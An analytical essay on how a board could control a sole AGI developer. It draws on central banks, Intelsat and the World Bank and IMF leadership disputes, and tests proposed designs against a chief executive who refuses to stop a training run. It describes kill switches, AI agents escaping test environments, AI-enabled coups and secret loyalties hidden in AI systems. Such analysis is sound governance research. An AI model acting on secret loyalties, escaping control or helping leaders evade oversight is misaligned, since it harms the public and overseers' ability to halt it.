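The developer has the same commitment problem that justifies a central bank's independence. It can sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model, but once it has paid for the training, it will want to release the model. The main difficulty is that its goal, "benefit humanity", is so vague. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker complains that many independent regulators have several vague objectives of equal rank, and "benefit humanity" is vaguer than most of these. A board that pursued it seriously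 would have to decide who gets access to AGI and what happens to people who lose their jobs to it. Tucker would leave such choices to elected politicians.

A narrower goal would do much better. Lawmakers could tell the board to prevent a loss of control over AI systems. They would set the acceptable level of risk and keep decisions about access and profits for themselves. Like a central bank, the board would then be independent on one subject and have to explain its decisions.

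An AGI board's success would be hard to measure. A central bank gets inflation figures every month and can use them to correct its mistakes, but a board guarding against catastrophe would appear successful until the first one happened. An outside body could count smaller failures, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment, and publish the number. But if the developer supplied the data, it could lower the count by looking less carefully for failures.

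### Undemocratic, or captured by the banks

Critics object that voters cannot remove independent officials. The majority in the FTC case argued similarly that officials answer to the president, who answers to the people, so officials whom the president cannot dismiss break that chain. Tucker replies, in an essay for the Cato Institute, that a central bank exists "at the assembly's pleasure". Elected legislators write its mandate and can change or withdraw it, though they cannot interfere with each decision.

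American history supports Tucker's reply. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter, then won re-election easily, and the bank lost its national role when the charter ran out. Financial panics followed over the next 80 years, so ending that role may have been a mistake, but voters had the power to make that choice. The reply is less convincing for the European Central Bank, because a single country can block a change to its treaty. It would also fail for an AGI developer that had become too powerful for a legislature to control, so lawmakers would have to set the terms of its independence before then.

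Other critics think central banks serve the banks they supervise. Commercial banks own the Fed's regional banks and elect most of their directors. In late 2008 Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board while he was a director of Goldman Sachs, which the Fed had just begun to supervise, and he bought more Goldman shares that December. He resigned from the New York Fed in May 2009, after the purchases became public, and said that critics had mischaracterised his conduct. Since 2010, the directors who represent the commercial banks have had no vote on who becomes a regional bank's president. The governors, who are in charge of bank supervision, also have seven of the twelve votes on interest rates, and the regional presidents have the other five.

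If Posen is right, however, the banks' influence is part of why independence works. Lenders lose money when inflation is unexpectedly high, so a powerful industry has a reason to defend a central bank that keeps inflation low. An AGI developer's board would have no such ally, because it would oversee only the developer, whose staff and investors would usually gain from going faster. Cautious directors would need support from groups that would bear the risks without sharing much of the profit, such as insurers or the governments of other countries. A charter could let some of these groups appoint directors.

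## Directors who answer to humanity or to member states: charter law, Intelsat and the World Bank

A charter that lets insurers or foreign governments appoint directors must also specify whom those directors serve. They could owe their duty to humanity, like the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, or answer to the governments that appointed them, like the directors of the World Bank.

### What a duty to humanity asks of a director

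OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter is a statement of principles, not the company's legal founding document, and by itself it probably gives nobody a right to sue. It gained some legal weight in October 2025, when, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI promised that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) makes newer commitments, such as resisting the concentration of power in a few hands, but does not mention a fiduciary duty.

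A trustee who manages money for two children owes a duty to people a court can identify. Once grown, either child can demand the accounts and sue over missing money. Nobody has a comparable right against OpenAI's directors just as a member of humanity. If courts gave everyone that right, the directors could face thousands of lawsuits with conflicting demands.

People's interests in AGI conflict. Suppose a new model would help cure a fatal disease but had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another year of testing would halve that chance. Patients with a few months to live would want the model now, while their grandchildren would probably prefer to wait. Trust law requires trustees to treat beneficiaries impartially, but that is little help in choosing between the two groups.

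The directors could also defend either releasing the model or holding it back, so there is no equivalent of the missing money to show that they had breached their duty. OpenAI's Charter makes one promise that would be much easier to check, which is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if it comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. People could argue about the odds, but they could easily see whether OpenAI was still competing.

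### Who can sue

| Legal form | Who can sue the people in charge | What a judge would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Charity, such as OpenAI's nonprofit | The state's attorney general and, in some states, a director | Did the directors loyally and carefully pursue the charity's purpose? |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | Stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | Did the directors inform themselves, avoid conflicts of interest and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve? |
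| Purpose trust, such as Anthropic's | Whoever the trust's terms name, or someone a court appoints if they name nobody | Did the trustees pursue the stated purpose? |

Only the charity has a public official whose job includes suing on humanity's behalf. For OpenAI, that official is mainly Delaware's attorney general. In a public benefit corporation, only investors can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. While OpenAI remained unlisted, they would need shares worth $10 billion to do so, based on its October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion. In a large listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a small fund worried about safety could buy the right to sue.

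The fund would still probably lose. Under Delaware's statute, directors satisfy their duty if they meet the lenient test in the table, which is close to the business judgment rule. They also owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Since 2020, failing to balance the interests properly has not counted as disloyalty unless the company's charter says otherwise, so the charter can excuse directors from paying damages for it. A stockholder could still ask a judge to stop a decision, but would have to show that it was indefensible.

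Letting individual directors sue might be more useful. California gives this right to directors of charities incorporated there. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held, in *Turner v. Victoria*, that a director who has sued can continue the case after losing the board seat. A cautious director who had already sued could therefore still put the evidence before a judge after being voted off the board. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, so its directors cannot count on this rule, but a new developer's charter could give its directors a similar right.

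### Whether power creates the duty

Some legal scholars think duties to humanity can exist even if nobody has written them into a charter. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent make the case for states. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people and institutions hold discretionary power over the interests of others who cannot exercise that power themselves.
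2. Everyone has an equal claim to freedom, so nobody may hold such power over others simply for their own ends.
3. The power is therefore legitimate only if its holder must use it on behalf of the people subject to it, as a guardian must.
4. States hold this kind of power over everyone in their territory, and sometimes over outsiders, such as refugees at the border.
5. States are therefore fiduciaries for their own people and, in some matters, for humanity.

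Eyal Benvenisti reaches a more modest conclusion in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). Governments control parts of a shared planet, and their decisions affect foreigners who have no vote. Because foreigners have the same moral worth as citizens, a government should let them be heard, consider their interests, give them reasons, and accommodate them when doing so places little burden on its own people. Otherwise, it may put its own citizens first.

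Neither work is about AI companies, but the first three premises of Criddle and Fox-Decent's argument do not depend on the power-holder being a state. They seem to cover the board of a sole AGI developer whose decisions expose everyone to danger. A critic could accept the first two premises and reject the third. If nobody agreed to let the board take such risks, perhaps it should not have that power at all, however conscientiously it uses it.

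A duty this broad can also let its holder do whatever it prefers. After the First World War, the League of Nations let South Africa govern what is now Namibia as part of "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa later imposed apartheid there. Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1966, by its president's casting vote, that they had no legal right to enforce the trust. The Namibians could not sue there either, because the court hears disputes only between states.

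Criddle and Fox-Decent can reply that a fiduciary may not dominate people or use them as mere tools, so apartheid was clearly a breach. That is convincing for apartheid but gives little guidance on when to release an AI model. Benvenisti's duties are easier to apply. A charter could require the board to invite objections from other governments before a larger training run and answer them in writing. A judge could then tell whether the board had followed the procedure, though the board could still make a bad decision.

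### Intelsat: votes by use

Intelsat ran the first global system of communications satellites, and its board members represented particular countries. Most member governments chose a state telephone company to invest and vote for them, while the United States chose Comsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreement of 1964 based votes on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share would shrink as more countries joined, but never below 50.5%.

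The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the European members could block such a decision by voting together. On some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan alone.

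A permanent agreement replaced these terms in 1973. *Article IX*, the agreement's voting rules as reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, provides for about 20 governors, plus up to five for regional groups of smaller members. Votes still followed investment, which followed use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. The other governors shared any excess equally. If the United States had been entitled to 50% of the votes and there were 20 other governors, each of them would have gained half a percentage point.

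The governors were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block a decision under the first rule by itself, but it needed three allies to block one under the second.

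By 1996 the American investment share had fallen to 19%, still the largest among 139 members, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) explains that competitors had complained about Intelsat's legal privileges, and its own decision-makers thought it reacted too slowly to the market. Slow decisions would be less of a fault in an AGI project, provided that the project could not continue the disputed work while its members argued.

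Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its vote, and even a smaller vote later in return for control at the start. It is weaker evidence of how such a board handles a serious conflict, because Intelsat's members settled most matters unanimously. The board did dismiss its director general, Richard Colino, in December 1986 during an investigation into irregular payments, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud. But a chief executive who wanted to build AGI faster might be harder to dismiss than one accused of fraud, because several governments might support them.

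Tying votes to use, as Intelsat did, would be a mistake. The country that used AGI most would gain the most votes, and its economy would also suffer most from a halt. Fixed voting shares for the founding members would avoid this, though the United States might demand a large one.

### Whom an executive director serves

The World Bank lends to poorer countries, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis. Each has a board of about two dozen executive directors, who work full time at its headquarters. A few large shareholders have their own directors, while most other countries form groups that each share one. Each director casts all the votes of the countries that chose them as a block, even if those countries disagree.

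Under the founding agreements, the head and staff of each institution owe their duty entirely to the institution, but no such clause covers the executive directors. The institution pays them and they share responsibility for running it, but they also take instructions from their governments. US law requires the Treasury to give the US director specific instructions on many subjects. A director's vote counts even if it goes against the government's instructions, but a director who votes that way is unlikely to keep the job for long.

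Divided loyalty is a weakness if the board has to judge evidence impartially, but it can help directors in a conflict with the institution's head. Each director has a government's support, which OpenAI's directors did not have in 2023.

### Wolfowitz: the board gets its way

In 2007 the World Bank's board forced out the bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, who had refused to leave. Wolfowitz had been US deputy defense secretary and a leading architect of the Iraq war before President Bush chose him for the bank in 2005. His companion, Shaha Riza, already worked there, so she moved to the State Department to avoid a conflict of interest but stayed on the bank's payroll. Wolfowitz arranged the terms himself, and her salary rose from about $133,000 to nearly $194,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wolfowitz faulted for ‘damage done’ to the World Bank*.

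The arrangement became public in early April 2007. Wolfowitz apologised, and less than an hour later the staff association called on him to resign, Inter Press Service reported. Graeme Wheeler, one of his two deputies and his own appointee, also urged him to go, according to a Reuters report in China Daily (2007). The Daily Star's *Wolfowitz must quit, say ex-World Bank executives* (2007) describes a letter from 42 former officials, including 18 former vice presidents and senior vice presidents, who wrote that he had lost the trust of staff "at all levels".

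On May 14 a seven-member committee reported to the board that Wolfowitz had broken his contract, the code of conduct and several staff rules. The White House asked for a delay, but the directors published the report that evening. The US Treasury secretary told the governments of other large economies that the facts did not justify dismissal.

No president had ever been forced out, and the bank had no procedure for it. The United States held 16.4% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needed an 85% majority. But the bank's founding agreement specifies only that a president leaves office "when the Executive Directors so decide", and most decisions need a simple majority. European countries together had more than twice as many votes as the United States. DW's *Chasm Between US, Europe* (2007) reports that a vote would have left the Americans in the minority.

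The Europeans preferred to avoid a vote. Many of their officials indicated that Bush could choose the next president if Wolfowitz left voluntarily, according to The New York Times' *Wolfowitz resigns from World Bank* (2007). Wolfowitz insisted that the board first accept that he had acted in good faith. The directors accepted this on May 17 in a statement that also blamed "a number of mistakes" on "a number of individuals" (World Bank, 2007), and he announced he would leave on June 30. The staff association was dismayed that he would stay another six weeks, though he reportedly agreed to make no major decisions before then.

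Wolfowitz thought some of his opponents wanted revenge, and resentment over Iraq and his management surely made them more eager to remove him. But they had tolerated him for almost two years before the salary affair gave them documents, a committee's findings and a reason to act together.

### Georgieva: a divided board keeps its leader

In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed Altman's dismissal, alleged that Kristalina Georgieva and others had put "undue pressure" on World Bank staff to improve China's place in a ranking of business conditions. Georgieva was the bank's second-ranking official at the time of the alleged pressure and had since become the IMF's managing director. The bank had wanted China's support for a large increase in its capital during that period, according to BusinessLIVE's *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary* (2021). Georgieva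 rejected the findings about her.

The IMF's board held eight meetings on the matter, at one point questioning Georgieva for more than five hours, but at first failed to agree. The United States and Japan wanted her to resign, while China and many European countries supported her, according to Central Banking's *IMF board fails to decide on Georgieva*. African finance ministers also backed her, although Quartz's *Why African countries are supporting IMF's Kristalina Georgieva* notes that a public relations firm working for Georgieva issued their statement.

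On October 11 the IMF board expressed "full confidence" in Georgieva. Crutsinger and Kurtenbach (2021), in *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, quote the board's finding that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she played an improper role. By then the United States had stopped short of opposing her. The U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021) records the view that there was no basis for a change in leadership "absent further direct evidence".

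### Why one left and the other stayed

The United States, the largest shareholder, did not get its first choice either time. It defended Wolfowitz, but he left, and it reportedly wanted Georgieva to go but had to accept that she would stay. The European governments got what they wanted in both cases. Together they had more votes than the United States, and their interests may have influenced their judgment. By custom an American runs the World Bank and Europeans choose the head of the IMF, so forcing out Georgieva would have meant losing their own candidate.

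The evidence also differed. Wolfowitz had given written instructions about Riza's pay, so the argument was mostly about whether he had misunderstood the ethics committee's advice. Georgieva disputed the investigators' account of her role, and the board did not think they had proved it. A board that disagrees about the facts will tend to leave the leader in place, because only dismissal needs a majority. The same would happen at an AGI project if the governments' experts disagreed about a failed safety test.

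Staff probably mattered more than either board's formal rules suggest. Wolfowitz could hardly run the bank when his deputy and the staff association wanted him gone, and the committee warned that the scandal could make it harder to raise money. IMF employees did not revolt publicly in the same way against Georgieva, whose alleged misconduct had taken place at another institution. At OpenAI, the staff supported the chief executive, and the board lost.

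The United States lost little by giving way over Wolfowitz because it kept the right to choose his successor, Robert Zoellick, and the bank's work continued. It could lose much more if an international board ordered a halt to AGI development. If the project's data centres and most of its staff were in the United States, the government could also keep the computers running after losing the vote.

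## Proposed boards for a single AGI developer, tested on a refusal to stop

The government of the country where an AGI project has most of its computers and staff could keep the computers running after the project's board had voted to turn them off. Two of the published designs for a single developer therefore include off switches that other countries could use. The designs also differ in how easily the board could order a halt and whether it could dismiss a chief executive who refused.

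### Four designs

The proposal in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) is the closest to the present system. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, describes a listed American company, "AGI Corp", whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The US government could make it the only developer by hindering its rivals and not enforcing antitrust law. Ordinary corporate law would apply, and the company's charter might require more frequent board meetings and give the board more resources for oversight.

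Forethought proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is that the United States would run the project day to day, while the other countries would influence only a few decisions.

Hastings-Woodhouse designs a project under the US government's direct control. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, whose members the president might appoint the same way as those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a European research institution named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. The institution would not be the only developer, but the plan for its board is unusually detailed.

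| | AGI Corp | Intelsat for AGI | US government project | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | Shareholders | Each country with more than 1% of the investment sends a governor | The president, with the Senate's consent | Each member country nominates one person, whom a supermajority must approve |
| Votes on the board | Normally one per director | By investment, with 52% for the US | Presumably one per member | Partly by investment |
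| What needs a supermajority | Nothing specified | Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the contractor | Passing a safety checkpoint or resuming after a pause | Major decisions |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | The contractor's own board | Not specified | The board |

AGI Corp's board could be weaker than the table suggests. In Bostrom's example, there are three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and founders might get the third class. If everyone else's shares carried one vote, the founders would have a majority with just over 0.1% of the company, and could replace any director who tried to stop them. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. One commenter on a later version of his paper would accept the model only if it heavily diluted or redistributed the early shareholders'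 stakes.

In Forethought's plan, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The eight founders other than the United States share 15% of the votes. Countries and companies that join later can buy 23%, but companies get no vote. Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody else received their votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, which under the draft treaty would be enough to make major decisions alone. A cap on any one country's votes, like the 40% limit at the original Intelsat, would prevent this.

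The rules in Hastings-Woodhouse's project favour caution. Technical staff would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. They would need to do this before starting training, before its later stages, before using the model inside the project and before giving it more access. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, two members could block any of these steps.

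*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for restricting AI development, not for running a project. Its executive council, initially the United States and China, can take positive decisions only by consensus, and either country can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. If a developer's board needed consensus to order a halt, any one member could keep the work going.

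### AGI Corp: the board wins unless the president steps in

Suppose a safety test goes badly, and a narrow majority of the board orders the developer to stop a training run. The chief executive refuses, with the support of senior staff and the host government. If no founder can outvote the board's supporters, the dispute at AGI Corp might go roughly as follows.

| Day | What happens | Who has to act |
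|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chief executive refuses to stop the run. The same majority of directors dismisses the chief executive and names a successor. | The directors |
| 1 | The successor tells staff to stop, and tells banks and suppliers to ignore the old management. | Employees and suppliers |
| 2–14 | The board asks Delaware's Court of Chancery to confirm the successor and forbid further training. | A judge |
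| 15–30 | The old management defies the court, which can fine or jail them for contempt. The board seeks help where the data centre is. | Local courts and police |
| Any day | The president orders the company to continue, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. | Federal courts, which may take months |

These times are guesses. The court estimate comes from the Hershey case, in which a judge froze the sale 12 days after the attorney general asked. A court can act faster in an emergency.

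From day 0, employees have a duty to obey the successor. If AGI Corp rents its computers, the supplier could end the run on day 1, and would probably fear being sued if it kept serving people with no right to the account. If the company owns its data centres, the board needs someone inside who is willing to turn the computers off.

The president's order might be unlawful, but it would give employees and suppliers a reason to continue until a court ruled on it. Large training runs usually last weeks or months, so this one might finish before the ruling.

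Bostrom argues that US law protects private property more strongly than treaty promises, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for anything it takes. One of his examples is the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty guaranteed to the Sioux. The US Army seized the land in 1876–77. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure was illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million, but they did not get the land back. AGI Corp's shareholders might likewise receive money years after a seizure, but that would not stop the training run.

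In a reply to readers, Bostrom says the model offers "something of a dual veto structure", because a step would need the support of both the company and the host government. That would help if the government wanted to stop a reckless company, or if the company's managers resisted a reckless government. In this case, though, the government and the managers both want to continue. In practice, whoever controls the company's computers holds its veto, and the board has lost that control.

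Bostrom also suggests a technical safeguard. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while at least N messages arrived. With nine countries and N set at four, any six could stop the computers by withholding their messages. If the messages were due daily, the run would end within about a day. The safeguard is meant to protect foreign investors if the United States seizes the company, so it might cover a presidential order to override the board, but probably not a quarrel between the board and its chief executive. The government would also physically control the data centres and could try to remove the mechanism.

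### The public projects: a lost vote, a dismissed board and an unclear rule

In Forethought's plan, the United States could block the order to stop on day 0. Stopping a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would decide, and the United States has 52% of the votes.

The other countries would have more power later, when the project wanted to release the model. Four of the founders could block the release, since that would leave only five in favour. But blocking it then would be too late if the model had escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

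The founders could also use the kill switches, which Forethought includes in case the United States takes control of the data centres for itself. The plan gives the leaders of every founding member access to them. If each country could act alone, New Zealand could stop the run within minutes, without a vote. The United States would then probably try to restart the half of the computers on its territory. That might take hours or months, depending on how well the engineers had protected the switches, and no court could settle the matter in that time.

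Forethought would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect a stored model better than one in training, because the computers need the weights in usable form during training. According to a footnote in the plan, the United States might not accept the kill switches, in which case each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

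The US government project's rules work better when only a narrow majority wants to halt a run. Three of five votes would presumably be enough, since Hastings-Woodhouse asks for supermajorities only on decisions that are more consequential and harder to reverse. Restarting the run would then take four votes. The president could order a halt alone, but the design includes no matching power to order a restart.

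The president could respond on day 1 by dismissing the three members. Given the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, they would probably lose a lawsuit to get their seats back. If the law required four votes regardless of vacancies, the two remaining members could not restart the run until the Senate confirmed two more, which usually takes weeks or months.

The president might also tell the project's staff to ignore the board. A federal judge could order them to stop, but the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Congress could cut off the money, though probably not before the run had finished.

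The board's best chance of enforcing a pause might therefore be a technician. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff trigger an immediate pause through one designated official. The staff member might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that this arrangement creates a risk of sabotage. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so nobody could turn them off remotely. But the board would have the same access to them as contractors who work there, and could keep its own representative on site.

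At the European institution, a narrow majority of the member countries' board would struggle to order a halt, however the rules classified it. A major decision would need a weighted supermajority, and a day-to-day one would belong to the Executive Director, who is supposed to have full autonomy over such matters. The board could replace the director, but Petropoulos and colleagues do not specify what majority this would take. A dismissed director could go to the EU's courts but would normally be out of office during the case. If the director refused to leave, the EU would depend on the host country, because it has no police force of its own to send into a data centre. The board might also learn of the failed test late, because the director would report to it only every quarter.

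### Staff with nowhere else to go

A sole developer's employees could not threaten to move to a rival, as OpenAI's did in 2023. If the board wanted a halt, a walkout would help bring it about. The greater danger is that the staff would stay and keep taking orders from the former chief executive. This could be more likely with only one employer, because a researcher who supported the board and lost might never do such work again. The chief executive could use that threat without stating it. When Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI in 2020, they could leave and continue similar research at their own company.

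A host government that supported the chief executive could also create a rival by moving the staff and computers to a new organisation. Members of Forethought's proposed project would promise not to train the most advanced models outside it, but the United States has broken a similar promise before. Wartime agreements with Britain said that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. As Bostrom recounts, the United States cut Britain off in 1946 with the same law that created the Atomic Energy Commission. Britain then had to recreate the technology at great expense.

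### AI systems that replace the staff

If AI systems did most of the work, the chief executive would need fewer people's consent. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse an order. Advanced AI would weaken this check in three ways. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

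A board's chance of stopping a training run could depend heavily on how many people are needed to keep it going. Suppose each of them has a 10% chance of obeying the board and refusing to continue, regardless of what colleagues do. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%, if the run needs 50 people, but 27% if it needs three. In reality, people influence one another and the chief executive would choose the three carefully, so the chance with three could be even lower.

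Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In the dispute over the training run, the project's leader and the head of state are already on the same side. Forethought also argues in *AGI and World Government* that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them or "simply start ignoring their demands". It adds that company boards are neither designed nor tested for governing political power.

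AI workers could also help the board if they followed its instructions, and the same note suggests that the board is the most obvious choice to instruct them. If the AI systems that ran the data centre were built to stop when the board told them to, the chief executive would have to find people who could do the work without them. Unlike the employees who signed the letter to OpenAI's board, these systems would have no shares to protect and no friendship with the chief executive. Forethought's plan makes limits on the AI's loyalties a major decision, which the United States could not make alone. Its example of such a limit is a rule against loyalty to any single country or person.

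But the board would have to give this instruction before the dispute and check that the staff had carried it out. The people best able to check would usually work for the chief executive, so the board would need outside experts. Those experts would need full access to the training process, because testing or examining only the finished model might not reveal a secret loyalty someone had hidden in it.

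### Secrecy and the host government's interests

A sole developer would probably be secretive, either because its work was classified or because it feared theft. Its directors would already have no competitor's results for comparison, and the secrecy would mean they also heard less from journalists and outside researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes replacing some of these sources with internal ones. Staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe before each major step, and another would audit the safety work.

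Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which American officials use to alert the president to threats. According to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, critical intelligence used to take nine and a half hours to reach the White House, and within a year of its introduction CRITIC had brought this down to under an hour. But such a system would help little if a technician's manager could decide that there was nothing to report.

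Stock-market rules would force AGI Corp to disclose more than a private company has to, and would add protections for whistleblowers. But Bostrom also considers listing the company offshore, for instance in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, to minimise those duties. That would simplify running the company but also make it easier to mislead the board.

Secrecy could also help a cautious board in a dispute, because employees with security clearances could not easily organise a public revolt like the one at OpenAI. The board would have more time to appoint a successor and arrange the handover. But the board would also find it hard to appeal to the public, and the host government might withdraw the directors' clearances, as the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's.

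Perhaps the host government would side with the board. It would have less reason to fear a pause if no other country were close to AGI, and an accident would put its own citizens at risk. A government also has far more force than any company, so the chief executive could hardly hold out for long against both it and the directors. Bostrom suggests close contact between the developer and the government, such as regular meetings with a task force of technical experts and senior officials. Officials could then learn why the test result was alarming, but the chief executive could also gain allies among them before the board needed their support.

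One commenter on Bostrom's paper worried that the people who build a superintelligence could make it serve them at the expense of the public and the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials also misuse their positions, so this risk counts against a company only if it is worse there than in government. Forethought prefers a project with several governments, because the others could resist if one became more authoritarian. Bostrom doubts that such a project could be set up quickly or keep its secrets with staff from many countries. He also thinks wealthy private investors would have a personal reason to defend the developer against a government takeover. The argument about investors is weaker when the government supports the chief executive, since investors who want the returns from AGI may support the chief executive too.

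Forethought calls its note a work in progress that it does not intend to pursue, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It worries that an international project would make slow or poor decisions and would concentrate too much power. Bostrom likewise says he proposes the company model without very strong conviction, and warns that rules made in the usual way could not keep up with very fast progress. The outcome would then depend more on the judgement and values of the few people in key positions. If progress were that fast, even two weeks in court could be too long, and the board's choice of chief executive might matter more than its power to dismiss one.
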